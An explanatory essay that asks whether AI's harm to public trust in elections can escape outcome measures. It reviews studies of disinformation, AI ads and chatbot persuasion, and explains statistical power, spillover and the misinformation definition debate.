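# Why catastrophic AI harms may escape outcome-based measurement

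## What does it mean for a harm to escape outcome measures?

People usually judge the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does to a society by outcome measures, which count or score discrete results such as votes moved, money lost or incidents logged. Some of the harms that researchers and officials fear from AI might not change these measures. For example, people could come to rely less on recorded evidence, public institutions or one another while election results and accident figures look much the same.

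Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the United States midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party, which then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Texas, although he was depicted in deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio of a real person) more often than almost any other candidate. The common verdict was that the ads didn't sway voters (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

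Commentators tend to pair that verdict with a worry about trust. Two months before the vote, Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared voters would start to doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes. The week after the vote, experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) said the real harm was deeper divisions and lost trust. An earlier example is the Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, an analysis of the 2024 elections. It acknowledged that nobody had identified a direct, quantifiable effect on outcomes, but asserted that misuse of AI was eroding public trust in elections and conceded that such dynamics are hard to measure.

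If a claim stays the same after every election, either it concerns something that election results can't reveal or it can't be proved false. For a claim about public trust, telling which requires evidence about trust itself. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data in which election officials, who regard trust as their most valuable asset, name damage to public trust as one of their main concerns about AI-generated content. This is decent evidence of what officials fear, but it doesn't yet show that voters trust elections less.

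In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, distinguishes AI's effect on votes from its effect on trust. He thinks AI will not swing elections in the near future because political views are hard to shift, persuasive messages have to compete for people's scarce attention, and participants in the experiments where chatbots changed minds were paid to talk to them. But if people come to think that AI is making news and public institutions worse, or that politicians use it to meddle with elections, democracy could become more brittle, "even if this is not or barely happening". On this view, people could lose trust even if AI changed no votes, because the loss depends on what they believe has happened.

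The claim about votes and the claim about trust need different evidence. To test the claim about votes, researchers would have to compare how people voted with how they would have voted without the AI content. The trust claim requires comparing how much people rely on election offices, news and recorded evidence with how much they would otherwise have relied on them. Simon supports the trust claim mostly by noting that people in many countries expect AI to make the news media, governments and parties worse. That expectation is a reason to look for falling trust, but it doesn't show that trust has fallen.

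The trust claim also has several versions, each with a different cause. Walker's experts blame the fakes, while Simon blames institutions' own use of AI. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a long review of the evidence on AI and elections, add that press coverage may lower trust, whatever AI does, if it persuades people that AI corrupts elections. They expect this effect to be small compared with older, structural causes of declining trust. A survey that found lower trust after an election would be consistent with any of these explanations.

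### Proxies and diffuse harms

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Vote totals directly measure who won an election, but they are a proxy when someone uses them to judge whether the election left a democracy healthy. Trust has no direct measure, so every figure for it, including survey results, is a proxy, and the practical choice is between better and worse proxies.

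A diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people and a long time, with no single event to mark it, unlike a bridge collapse, which has a date, a place and a list of victims. If a million people each become slightly less willing to believe an accurate flood warning, incident databases don't record the change.

Such a harm escapes an outcome measure when the measure would read much the same with the harm as without it. Probability theory makes the consequence exact. Someone who learns the reading should multiply their prior odds of the harm by this ratio:

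P(reading, given the harm) / P(reading, given no harm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that election results would look normal 90% of the time after a serious loss of trust and 100% of the time without one. Someone who thought such a loss was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 47% after seeing a normal election. The normal election is therefore weak evidence that trust has held, so it would be a mistake to conclude from unchanged results that the damage must be to trust.

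### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means willingness to rely on a person, source or institution without checking. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) explains in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people have no need to trust where they have guarantees or proofs. Trustworthiness is whether the person, source or institution deserves that reliance.

People can misplace trust or wrongly refuse it, and O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives an example of each. Investors, including supposedly canny professionals, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles, and so put their own and other people's children at risk. Because the investors needed to be more suspicious and the parents less so, O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild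 trust'?*, rejects "more trust" as a goal and prefers that people place and refuse trust intelligently.

A fall in trust is therefore a harm only when the thing people stop trusting deserved their trust. Simon's argument covers two cases that call for opposite judgements. Voters who believe that AI rigged an honest count have stopped trusting something that deserved their trust, and that is a harm. But Simon also warns against "indiscriminate and irresponsible" use of AI by institutions. If a newspaper fills its pages with unchecked machine-written copy and its readers stop relying on it, the readers have judged well. Society may be worse off without a reliable newspaper, but the damage lies in the newspaper's decline, and the readers' distrust protects them from it. Similarly, a viewer who believes fewer anonymous clips now that video is easy to fabricate may be right, but one who dismisses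 genuine footage from a source with a good record has lost something.

To show a harm, then, an investigator needs evidence about trustworthiness as well as trust, and opinion polls cover only trust. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Those percentages don't show how often doctors or journalists actually tell the truth. Evidence on that is much harder to get. O'Neill thinks this difficulty is fundamental, because a fraud that anyone can detect fails, so untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Polls don't settle how much people trust, either. O'Neill remarks that people who say they don't trust the police still call them when they expect trouble.

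### A reserve that can shrink unseen

In the 1960s, the political scientist David Easton divided public support for institutions into two kinds, which offers one explanation of how trust could fall for years without changing any visible result. Specific support is approval of what an institution and the people who run it are doing now. Diffuse support is a reserve of goodwill towards the institution itself, which outlasts bad results and lets people put up with decisions they dislike. ("Diffuse" here means not tied to any particular decision. The term is unrelated to diffuse harm.) A voter whose candidate has just lost may feel no specific support for the new government but still accept the result out of diffuse support for the system that produced it.

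People can lose goodwill toward an institution when they generalise from its present occupants. Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, gave the example of Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon from office in 1974. He asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents, and thought that "the attitudinal leap can be traumatic for a system". A viewer makes a similar leap when they go from doubting one suspicious video to doubting video in general.

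A toy calculation shows why outcomes may lag behind the decline that causes them. Suppose the losing side accepts an election result as long as its goodwill towards the system exceeds its grievance at losing. Goodwill starts at 100 and drops by 10 between elections, while the grievance stays at 45. The losers accept the first six results, as goodwill falls from 100 to 50, and refuse the seventh, when it reaches 40. An observer who recorded only whether the losers accepted would have six identical entries before the refusal, although goodwill had halved by the sixth.

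The six entries would be the same if goodwill had stayed at 100 throughout. Easton's distinction makes an unseen decline possible, but we would still need evidence that one is under way. In 2025, Simon and Altay saw little evidence that generative AI had produced widespread doubt about information in general. Reserves of goodwill can also grow, and Easton pointed to research on how public support for the Federal Republic grew in postwar Germany.

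Researchers have tried to measure the reserve separately from approval. Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus, who studied support for the US Supreme Court, treated diffuse support as the degree to which people think a court does its overall job impartially and competently. Easton suspected that this was still measuring approval of performance. *A Structural Model of Specific and Diffuse Support* recounts how Caldeira and Gibson took up the objection in 1992 and wanted tougher questions, about whether people would accept major changes to fundamental features of the court. Someone who dislikes a string of recent rulings but would still resist any attempt to strip the court of its powers has diffuse support without much specific support. Such questions are still proxies, but an investigator can ask them long before anybody defies a ruling.

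### Three ways of missing a harm

An investigator can miss a harm by measuring the wrong thing, measuring without a valid comparison, or measuring too early.

Officials who want to judge the quality of teaching in schools count exam passes because passes are easy to count. O'Neill points out that a school then has reason to choose whichever exam board sets the easier papers, even if the syllabus is worse. Passes go up while pupils learn less, which is more harmful than having no figure because the increase reassures people who see it. Using vote totals to judge trust is a milder case of measuring the wrong thing, since the totals are accurate but don't measure trust.

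An outcome measure can track the right thing and still miss a harm if there is nothing to compare the result with. Suppose a café hires a rude waiter in June and its takings are higher than in May. Tourists arrive every June, and with a polite waiter the takings would have risen further. To see the loss, the owner needs last June's figures or those of a similar café down the road. Even the other café's figures will mislead if annoyed customers tell their friends to avoid the whole street, because then both cafés lose trade and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers call this spillover, an effect that reaches the comparison group as well as the people exposed. The bare facts of the 2026 midterms also lack a comparison. Republican groups bought most of the AI ads and Republicans lost, but the ads could have won them votes, cost them votes or done nothing, since nobody could observe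 the same election without the ads. Effects on trust are even harder to measure, because news about deepfakes reaches people who have never seen one and who would otherwise serve as the comparison group.

An outcome measure can miss a harm if it is taken too early. Suppose a driver stops changing the engine oil and finds, two months later, that the car runs as well as an identical car with fresh oil. The comparison is sound and the finding is true of the second month, but the engine is still wearing. But "too early" can become an excuse that protects any prediction from any evidence, so a person who uses it needs to say when the damage should appear and in what form. A mechanic can do this, and doesn't have to wait for the engine to seize, because a sample of the oil will already contain metal.

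A harm can escape measurement without being large. "Catastrophic" here means severe, widespread and hard to reverse, and it requires neither a sudden event nor a death toll. An electorate that had lastingly stopped accepting honest vote counts would meet all three conditions, while a few thousand people wrongly doubting a genuine video for a week would meet none. Some writers on AI think many small harms could add up to a catastrophe without any decisive event, which they call accumulative risk. If they are right, outcome measures would detect the least in the early years, when the damage would be easiest to reverse.

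## What have studies of disinformation and elections found?

Most studies of online disinformation have not found that it changed how people voted. These are null results, meaning that researchers couldn't distinguish an effect from zero. Two of the most careful studies followed real voters through a US presidential campaign before generative AI was widely used. One covered Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016, and the other covered Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Both measured votes, but only the Facebook and Instagram study also measured whether people thought the election was legitimate, which is closer to measuring trust.

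### Russian accounts on Twitter

During the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, paid people to pose as Americans on social media. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied whether this changed anyone's mind. They used YouGov surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users, conducted in April and October 2016 and again after the vote. They also had the posts of every account those users followed, about 1.2 billion in all. Twitter later published the posts of the accounts it attributed to the agency, so the researchers could count how many each person might have seen.

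By the study's rough estimate, the agency's posts reached the timelines of 32 million Americans, but most of those people received very few. One percent of respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians, though the typical respondent's timeline contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

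Eady and colleagues detected no change in the opinions of people who received more of the posts. Respondents had given their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border and tariffs on China, before the campaign and again just before the vote. Those who were heavily exposed did not move towards Donald Trump's positions or come to see the two candidates as further apart. Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which show how large an effect the data can rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Social scientists usually call an effect of that size small.

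Eady and colleagues used their model to predict votes with and without the posts. The predicted vote for Trump was 0.18 percentage points lower with the posts. The 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency if she had also won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump's widest margin in those three states was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. (Eady and colleagues call Wisconsin his narrowest win, but Michigan was narrower.) An effect at the top of the interval therefore looks large enough to have changed who won.

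The effect was probably too small to change the election result, because the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If the posts affected nobody else and users voted at the same rate as other people, a rise of 0.78 points for Trump among users becomes about 0.16 points across the electorate. The margin would change by 0.33 points if all of those voters switched from Clinton. That would have been enough to flip Michigan but less than half of what Clinton needed in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

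The study has weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so the relationship may not be causal. One per cent of the sample is only about 15 people, so the estimates depend heavily on a small group, mostly committed Republicans. The posts could win Trump few new votes in this group because most of its members already supported him, but the same posts might have had more effect on undecided voters. Interviewed in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023), Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, stressed that the results cover neither Facebook nor Russia's hacking and leaking of documents. He also explained that the researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read.

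The study did not measure trust in elections. Eady and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that the Russian campaign had no effect on "faith in American electoral integrity", and suggest that it may have had its largest effect "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". On this account, talk of Russian interference made people doubt that Trump had won fairly and reduced their confidence in the electoral system, which may have made them more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This is plausible, but the evidence they cite is press commentary and a law journal article. If it is right, the damage spread to people who never received a Russian post, so comparing heavily exposed people with everyone else would not reveal it.

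### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, could test cause and effect because they randomly chose who would be paid to stay off the platforms for longer. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the comparison covers the remaining five. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Most participants complied, and the proportion logging in on a given day was about 83% lower among those offered $150.

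This experiment tested the combined effect of everything on the platforms, including accurate news. People who left Facebook knew less about current events, by about 0.10 standard deviations, but were somewhat better at telling true statements from false ones, although the latter result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Facebook carries both accurate and false information, so a small net effect could conceal two larger effects in opposite directions.

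Leaving either platform did not detectably change turnout, and the intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. The result for vote choice is less clear. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook changed the average score by −0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to −0.005. The same shift would occur if 1.3% of all participants switched from Trump to Biden, which could matter in a close election. The interval excludes zero, but the result narrowly failed the researchers' stricter test, which corrects for the number of outcomes they examined.

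The experiment therefore doesn't prove that Facebook has no effect on votes, but the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate. Leaving Facebook barely changed how people felt about Trump, so Allcott and colleagues would have expected the score to fall by only about 0.008.

The evidence on legitimacy is stronger. Participants said how far they agreed with six statements, for instance that elections are free from foreign influence and free from fraud. Leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks made no detectable difference to their answers, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. For comparison, college graduates outscored other participants on knowledge of the news by more than 0.5 standard deviations. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that social media rapidly destroys confidence in elections, because the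 five weeks fell during a campaign full of fraud allegations.

The one exception was among people who used Facebook more than the median participant, for whom access to it lowered perceived legitimacy. This result is tentative because the researchers compared many subgroups and some differences will appear by chance, though heavy users are the first group one would check for harm. Leaving Facebook also made people less likely to believe that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots, but it hardly changed their agreement with the general statement about fraud. If neither result is due to chance, people can give up a specific false belief about elections without becoming more confident in elections generally.

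From 4 to 16 November, perceived legitimacy fell substantially among Republicans and rose among Democrats. The experiment could not measure how much Facebook contributed to this change, which occurred in both groups, because Meta had reactivated the accounts on 4 November. Participants in both groups could then follow the dispute over the result on Facebook, as well as on television and in conversation. A further survey in December found no difference between the groups, so the earlier five weeks away had not measurably protected or harmed people.

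Time away from a platform lowered trust only in political information on that platform. For Facebook, this trust fell by 0.04 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a break may have made people notice how much poor information they had been getting. If so, the fall was an improvement by O'Neill's standard, because people placed less trust in information that didn't deserve it.

Other experiments have produced similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment during the 2020 campaign that reduced what 23,377 users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. The users encountered less uncivil language, but eight measures of their attitudes, including belief in false claims, showed no detectable change. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, an experiment during the French presidential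 election of 2022, confirmed that people who leave Facebook know less about the news. The effects are probably so small partly because there is little misinformation to remove. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* summarises earlier research in which political misinformation made up a tiny part of social media and Americans seldom shared it.

### AI fakes in the elections of 2024

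*AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell, 2024), a briefing for the Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 viral AI fakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had affected the results. Many people had expected AI to make disinformation more influential in 2024 because convincing fakes had become cheap to make.

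These counts are good evidence against the forecast of a flood of fakes, but much weaker evidence about harm. They give the same weight to a clip that everyone laughed at and a clip that half its viewers believed. They also leave out fakes shared in private messages, which researchers can't easily see.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections and judged that 39 of the 78 involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost a modest amount. They concluded that AI had added little to what someone intent on deceiving people could already do.

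The database contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. If the most convincing fakes went undetected, the review would miss the items that mattered most. But a fake has to reach many people to swing an election, and the more people see it, the more likely one of them is to check it. It is therefore implausible that many influential fakes went undiscovered, at least in national contests. This would be less surprising in a local race that no reporters covered.

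Simon and Altay explain the small effects partly by demand. People who want to read that their opponents are crooks already have plenty of material, and producing more doesn't give them more time to read it. The material doesn't need to be well made either, because a real photograph with a false caption will satisfy someone inclined to believe it. Tailoring a message to each voter also helps less than expected, since the campaign still has to get the message in front of the voter, and a good general message often works about as well.

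The Twitter data fit this explanation, since the Russian posts went mainly to people who already agreed with them. The explanation is less reliable for predicting future effects, because it assumes that people come across AI content much as they do other political content, as one item in a crowded feed, and a long conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that assumption.

### The American midterms of 2026

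AI-made advertising was no longer rare by 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), dated 4 September, that campaigns had made or enhanced at least 164 ads with AI, up from 33 in its first report in May. Spending on these ads was just under $80 million. By October the count had reached 220 ads and spending had reached at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) shows that the $137 million figure runs only to 11 October. This helps explain why the total published after the vote was higher, at $187 million.

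All of these totals are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers find AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and watching for telltale visuals, and they describe their figure as an undercount. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a report that found no disclaimer on more than 70% of AI campaign videos. As AI visuals improve, an undisclosed ad that no journalist writes about will become harder to identify. The researchers would then find a smaller share of AI ads each year, even if campaigns were making more.

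*Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) treats the effect of the ads as an open question, which is safer than the conclusion in Javaid's report for NPR that they didn't sway voters. Research on ordinary advertising suggests that ads could shift many votes without anyone noticing. A Cato Institute research brief reports that Facebook and Instagram ads had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes in 2020, and cites an estimate that television ads yield about 6 votes per $1,000. At that rate, $187 million would yield about 1.1 million votes. These would be very hard to see in the results because they would be spread over hundreds of contests and partly cancelled by the other side's spending.

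The calculation is crude because it assumes that every dollar of a large campaign works as well as the first. But it separates the effect of the ads from the effect of AI, which the verdict does not distinguish. The ads may have won votes, as ads generally do, but the same money spent on conventional ads may have won just as many, in which case AI made no difference. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to show some voters an AI-made ad and others a conventional ad with the same message.

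The midterms also don't show what campaigns with more experience using AI could achieve. The Republican strategists in Javaid's report said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

### Chatbots that change minds

Experiments find much larger effects when people talk to a chatbot than when they watch an ad. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

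Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A model optimised for persuasion shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and 36–42% of the initial change remained a month later. Training and prompting for persuasion mattered more than model size or tailoring to the individual. These techniques seemed to work by filling the conversation with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

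Opinions about candidates in a well-known race are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The same team also ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. Even the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect that earlier researchers had measured for political ads in 2016 and 2020.

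These findings and the null results from real campaigns can all be correct. The chatbot experiments measure what happens to people who are paid to spend several minutes in a political argument, while the typical respondent in the Twitter study received no Russian posts at all in the last month of the campaign. Persuasion that works well in an experiment can have no visible effect on an election if hardly anyone is exposed to it.

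A shift in attitudes also produces a much smaller shift in votes, because a Trump supporter who moves four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale will usually still vote for Trump. Some of the change in attitudes fades before polling day. In a real campaign, the other side can run a chatbot too, which would reduce the net effect on the result even if both chatbots persuaded people.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on reach. Suppose that a campaign gets 2% of voters into conversation with its chatbot, that 4% of those decide to switch sides, and that 40% of the switchers still hold to their decision on polling day. The share of the electorate that changes its vote is

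0.02 × 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.00032

or 32 voters in every 100,000, which no study of the size described here would detect. If the chatbot reached half the electorate and persuaded each person no better than before, the share would be 0.8%. The margin would shift by 1.6 points, about twice Trump's lead in Wisconsin in 2016. The null results come from campaigns in which persuasive content reached few people who were open to persuasion, and they would be a poor guide to an election in which large numbers of voters asked a chatbot whom to support.

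## What can a null result rule out?

When researchers report no detectable effect, the true effect may be tiny, or the study may have been too small to detect a large one. The harm may also have reached both groups they compared. Readers can usually tell from a study's size and design which of these explanations are still possible.

### How small an effect can a study find?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would be likely to find. Suppose researchers show AI fakes to 1,000 people chosen at random, show nothing to another 1,000, and ask everyone whether they trust election results. About half say yes. Even if the fakes change nobody's mind, the two groups' answers will differ slightly by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, which statisticians call the standard error, is

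√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0224

or 2.24 percentage points. By convention, researchers treat a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here that means a difference of at least 4.4 points, or 1.96 standard errors.

A true effect of exactly 4.4 points would still go unnoticed half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Researchers usually want an 80% probability of finding an effect that exists, which they call 80% power. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

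(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.24 ≈ 6.3 points

If the fakes lowered trust from 50% to 45%, a study of this size would miss the fall about 40% of the time.

Researchers need four times as many people to halve the minimum detectable effect. To detect an effect of half a point, they would need about 157,000 people in each group, for a total about four times the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their chatbot experiment.

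How much a null result should change someone's mind therefore depends on the size of the harm they suspected. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that fakes lower trust by 6.3 points and a 50% chance that they have no effect. The study with 1,000 people per group would produce a null result 20% of the time if fakes had the 6.3-point effect and 95% of the time if they had none, so a null result should lower that person's estimate of the chance of harm from 50% to about 17%. If the suspected fall is 3 points, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 43%. If it is half a point, the estimate should hardly change.

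An equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a size the researchers stated in advance, say 3 points, whereas the usual test checks whether it differs from zero. The study passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. With 1,000 people per group, the interval extends 3.7 points either side of the estimate, so the study would fail even if the two groups gave identical answers. With 10,000 per group, it extends only 1.2 points, and a study that estimated an effect of half a point would pass easily.

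Nothing in statistics determines what size to state. The Twitter study of Russian posts excluded effects above 0.2 standard deviations for most outcomes, which social scientists would call small. But on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.2 of one is 10 points. Most people would not call it small if the share of voters who trusted elections fell by 10 points. On the same conversion, the limit of 0.04 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues set on perceived legitimacy is 2 points, which makes theirs a far more informative null result. (Neither team asked a single yes-or-no question about trust, so the conversion only gives a sense of scale.)

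### Effects that reach the comparison group

Recruiting more people reduces error due to chance but does nothing about spillover. Suppose that 60% of people would trust election results in a society without AI fakes. The fakes lower trust by 3 points in everyone, because everyone hears about them, and by a further 0.2 points in people who actually see one. Trust is then 57% among the unexposed and 56.8% among the exposed. Researchers who compare the two groups will find

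56.8 − 57 = −0.2

while the loss to an exposed person, compared with a society without fakes, is

56.8 − 60 = −3.2

A trial with ten million participants would estimate the 0.2 very precisely and would still miss more than nine-tenths of the harm.

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) distinguishes the effects of local and global interventions on teenagers' mental health, using two imaginary trials. In the local trial, researchers pick one student in each school and ask some of those students to quit social media. In the global trial, they ask every student in some schools to quit. A student who quits alone still sees posts on friends' phones and still has friends who would rather be online than meet. Felton compares this to one smoker quitting in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers.

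Spillover can be much larger than the direct effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite an experiment in which Facebook showed American users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed over 80% of the total. Turnout may be unusually prone to spillover, though, because people readily copy friends who vote, whereas seeing a friend fall for a fake might just as easily put them on their guard.

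Spillover can also offset a harm. Felton notes that when social media use is widespread, companies come under pressure to remove harmful content. Suppose that fakes lower trust by 3 points in people who see them, but broadcasters respond by labelling their footage, which raises everyone's trust by 2 points. A trial would still find a loss of 3 points, although trust has fallen by only 1 point among exposed people and risen by 2 points among everyone else. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that such feedback can weaken or even reverse an effect, but they expect trials of social media mostly to underestimate effects. That expectation is reasonable for behaviour that people copy from each other, but less secure for trust in evidence, where people and institutions have obvious reasons to adapt.

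Trials that take something away can also miss effects that remain after their cause is removed, a pattern scientists call hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but it would be absurd to conclude that years of lessons had taught them nothing. A recent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, fits this pattern. Switching from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic one shifted users' political opinions, but the researchers detected no effect from switching the other way. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, staying away for six weeks instead of one did not measurably raise confidence in elections, but the experiment can't show whether years on the platform had already lowered it.

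### Averages and missing data

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that AI fakes lower trust by 20 points in the 1% of people who see the most of them, and not at all in anyone else. The average fall is 0.2 points, and researchers would need nearly a million people per group to detect it. If they could recruit only heavily exposed people, they would need about 100 per group. In the United States, 1% of adults is more than two million people, enough to threaten election workers or disrupt a count. But a loss of trust among those people is a different harm from a loss across the electorate, so it can't be used to defend a claim about the electorate as a whole.

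To find people who were heavily exposed, researchers need to know what people saw, and platforms hold most of that information. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang et al., 2026), an evidence summary commissioned by the UK Government Office for Science, describes how access has worsened. Meta, for instance, closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track public posts, and experts consulted for the summary said its replacement was not as good. A trial can estimate the effect on each person who sees a fake, but researchers also need to know how many people saw one to estimate the effect on a country.

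*When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes the trouble a New York University team had cataloguing political uses of AI around the 2024 US election. Meta labelled some political ads as digitally created but left the label out of the data that researchers could download, so the team had to look through the ads one at a time for a small line of grey text. The team also asked political consultants for examples and received very few. The finished archive had 71 entries, and three similar databases had fewer than 100 each.

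Brennen and colleagues conclude that there is too little data to say either that AI undermined the election or that it made no difference. They are right about the scale of AI use, which 71 examples can't establish, but too cautious about dramatic effects, since a widely seen fake is unlikely to go unnoticed.

### The dispute in *Nature*

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from evidence with these gaps. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see. For example, newspapers widely repeated Facebook's estimate that posts by the Internet Research Agency reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but few mentioned that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Exposure was also very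 uneven, with 1% of Twitter users accounting for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites during that campaign.

Budak and colleagues also argue that the growth of social media alongside polarisation and unrest doesn't show that social media caused them. They note that the anti-vaccine movement is as old as vaccines, and that France had a long history of street protest before the yellow vests organised on Facebook. In their view, there is no compelling evidence that false content causes massive social harm.

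In a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, Ullrich Ecker and others argued that misinformation threatens democracy more than people think. That December, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) made the case at greater length, replying that misinformation is not rare under a "reasonably" inclusive definition and that it does change important beliefs and behaviour.

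Much of the dispute is about how to define misinformation. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* (2024), Jennifer Allen and David Rand report that, in their research on vaccine hesitancy in the United States, misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination had nearly 50 times as much impact as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Much of that coverage appeared in reputable newspapers such as the *Chicago Tribune*. If it counts as misinformation, then misinformation is common and influential. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the sceptical review, told an interviewer that calling the *Tribune* story misinformation was not useful, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website. In the same article, Jon Roozenbeek, Ecker's co-author, agrees that misinformation in the narrow sense of fabricated news is scarce. The article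 cites an estimate that it makes up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet.

Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, also argue that exposure looks low in the *Nature* review because of how it defines misinformation, counting only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites. This is a little unfair, as the review also covers extremist YouTube channels and vaccine-sceptical content. But they are right that "is misinformation harmful?" is too broad a question to answer, and that researchers would learn more by asking when and how a particular kind of content affects a particular community.

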